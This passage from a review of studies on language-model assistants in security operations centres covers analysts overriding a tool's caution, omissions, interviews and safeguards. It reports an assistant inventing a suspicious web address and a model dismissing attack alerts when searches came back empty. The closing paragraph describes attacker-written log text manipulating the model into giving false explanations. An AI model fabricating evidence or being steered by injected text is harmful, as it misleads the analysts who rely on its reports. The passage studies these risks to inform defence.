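In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the case as harmless. Many of these alerts concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a machine inside a network reachable from outside. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students who run their own devices, and the analysts knew that such student use was ordinary at their university. The Companion had no source for that fact, so Banstola and colleagues attribute its caution to missing background knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

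The analysts' local knowledge was probably a better guide than the Companion's caution in most of these cases. But anyone who later reads the closed ticket will see a firm verdict and no sign that the evidence was inconclusive. The deletions could also affect attempts to calibrate a tool. If the SOC used its closed tickets to calculate how often tunnel alerts are attacks, the figure would reflect any mistakes the analysts had made.

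The researchers recorded one fabrication. In a ticket about a tunnel, the Companion named a web address as suspicious, but the address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. It had the form that the alert described, so nothing in the draft made it stand out. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from. The report mattered much more to these analysts than the conversation. They sent no follow-up message on 91 of the 108 tickets, and they asked the Companion to account for its method or source on only one.

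Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. The estimate relies on the analysts' recollection of how long tickets took without it. One analyst said the tool left more time "for going more in depth on the ticket", and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." If analysts spend the saved time on checking, the tool could improve their decisions, but the study didn't measure this.

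### Missing details

Screenshots help an analyst check what a report contains but not find what it leaves out. On 12 of the 108 tickets, analysts had to add details about the device, the user or the traffic because the Companion's tools had failed to find them.

Omissions were also a problem in a controlled study of incident summaries, which tell managers and other teams what happened in an attack. The study, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries became more readable and consistent, and took the analysts less effort.

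An omission is harder to notice than an invented fact because the reader has no sentence to check. A summary could be fully grounded and still leave out the one account the attacker used. An analyst who worked on the incident might notice, but the managers who receive the summary probably would not, which is a good reason to involve the analyst in writing it. But a more readable summary isn't necessarily more accurate, and an analyst who starts from a fluent draft might also overlook what it lacks.

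*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in which two researchers built several tools with analysts in a multinational company's security operations centre. One tool turned plain-English requests into log searches. In its first version, analysts had no convenient way to supply the details of an alert, so the language model filled in generic or invented values.

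An invented value in a search can do more harm than one in a report, because the search may find nothing. In the investigation study described earlier, GPT-4.1 dismissed nearly all attack alerts when its searches returned no results.

Hahn and colleagues added a separate box for log text and had analysts contribute examples of their own searches. Analysts then used the tool more and found it less disruptive. Another tool, which generated accounts of how an incident had happened, was instructed to write "Not available in provided data" wherever a detail was missing. This shows readers what is missing and discourages the model from guessing, but it would not prevent the model from misreading a value that is present, as GPT-4 did with the 71-minute connection.

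### What practitioners fear and what they do about it

Interviews can reveal concerns that usage records miss, but they record what people believe or remember, which may differ from what an observer would have seen. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers marked whether each claim was based on use of a language model or on expectation.

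The practitioners rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, ahead of hallucinations and data leaks. They blamed it on time pressure, fatigue, habit, and explanations that sound logical when they are wrong. A few admitted they did not always check a model's output. One SOC manager expected the problem to grow slowly, as people skip one review because the tool has worked well, then another, until the model makes more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". The field studies have not tested this prediction, which would require following the same analysts for longer than the Companion's four months.

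Some practitioners said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others thought the tools were most useful for junior staff. Banstola and colleagues offered the Companion only to analysts the SOC's managers judged experienced, to reduce the risk of missed errors. Experience may be a weak safeguard, though, because it did not predict who could explain an alert well in the European SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied.

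Many participants thought the main problem was missing context, not the language model. One manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. This is almost the same mistake as in the invented session with the new laptop. The researchers caution that the participants were experts in security, not language models, and may have misjudged the causes of some failures.

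A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. When the Companion's assessment differed from an analyst's, it already tended to be the more cautious of the two, and analysts repeatedly overruled it. Users could learn to dismiss warnings from an overly cautious tool, as they already do with noisy detectors.

There was a large gap between the safeguards that practitioners recommended and those they used:

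| Safeguard | Support in the interviews | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model relevant documents from the SOC | Almost all mentioned it | One participant |
| Further training on security data | Proposed as a general remedy | None |
| Running the model on the SOC's own systems | Almost all thought it would prevent data leaks | 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services |
| Having a person check the output | Most insisted on it | Described as normal practice, but a few sometimes skipped it |

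The table relies on what participants said, and people may exaggerate how carefully they check. The first and third safeguards are practical, because Hahn and colleagues used both in a working SOC. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for less guarded opinions in 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners. According to Banstola and colleagues, the posts show substantial use of language models, along with concerns about their reliability and the need to verify their answers.

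Many of the interviewed practitioners wanted a model to give its reasons and sources so that they could check them, but others doubted that this would help. One analyst had found that the cited sources were not always reliable, and a security engineer observed that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. The Companion's screenshots avoid part of this problem because they come from the database the tool consulted, whereas a written reason comes from the same model whose verdict the analyst is checking.

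Logs can contain text written by an attacker, and this text reaches the language model that explains the logs. The interviewers had left deliberate manipulation off their list of risks, but many participants brought it up unprompted. Participants who test defences by attacking them were especially worried about models with powerful permissions. One of them pointed out that a model on the SOC's own server is still a target. The Companion can only read data, so a manipulated model could not close a ticket or disable an account, but it could still give the analyst a false explanation.
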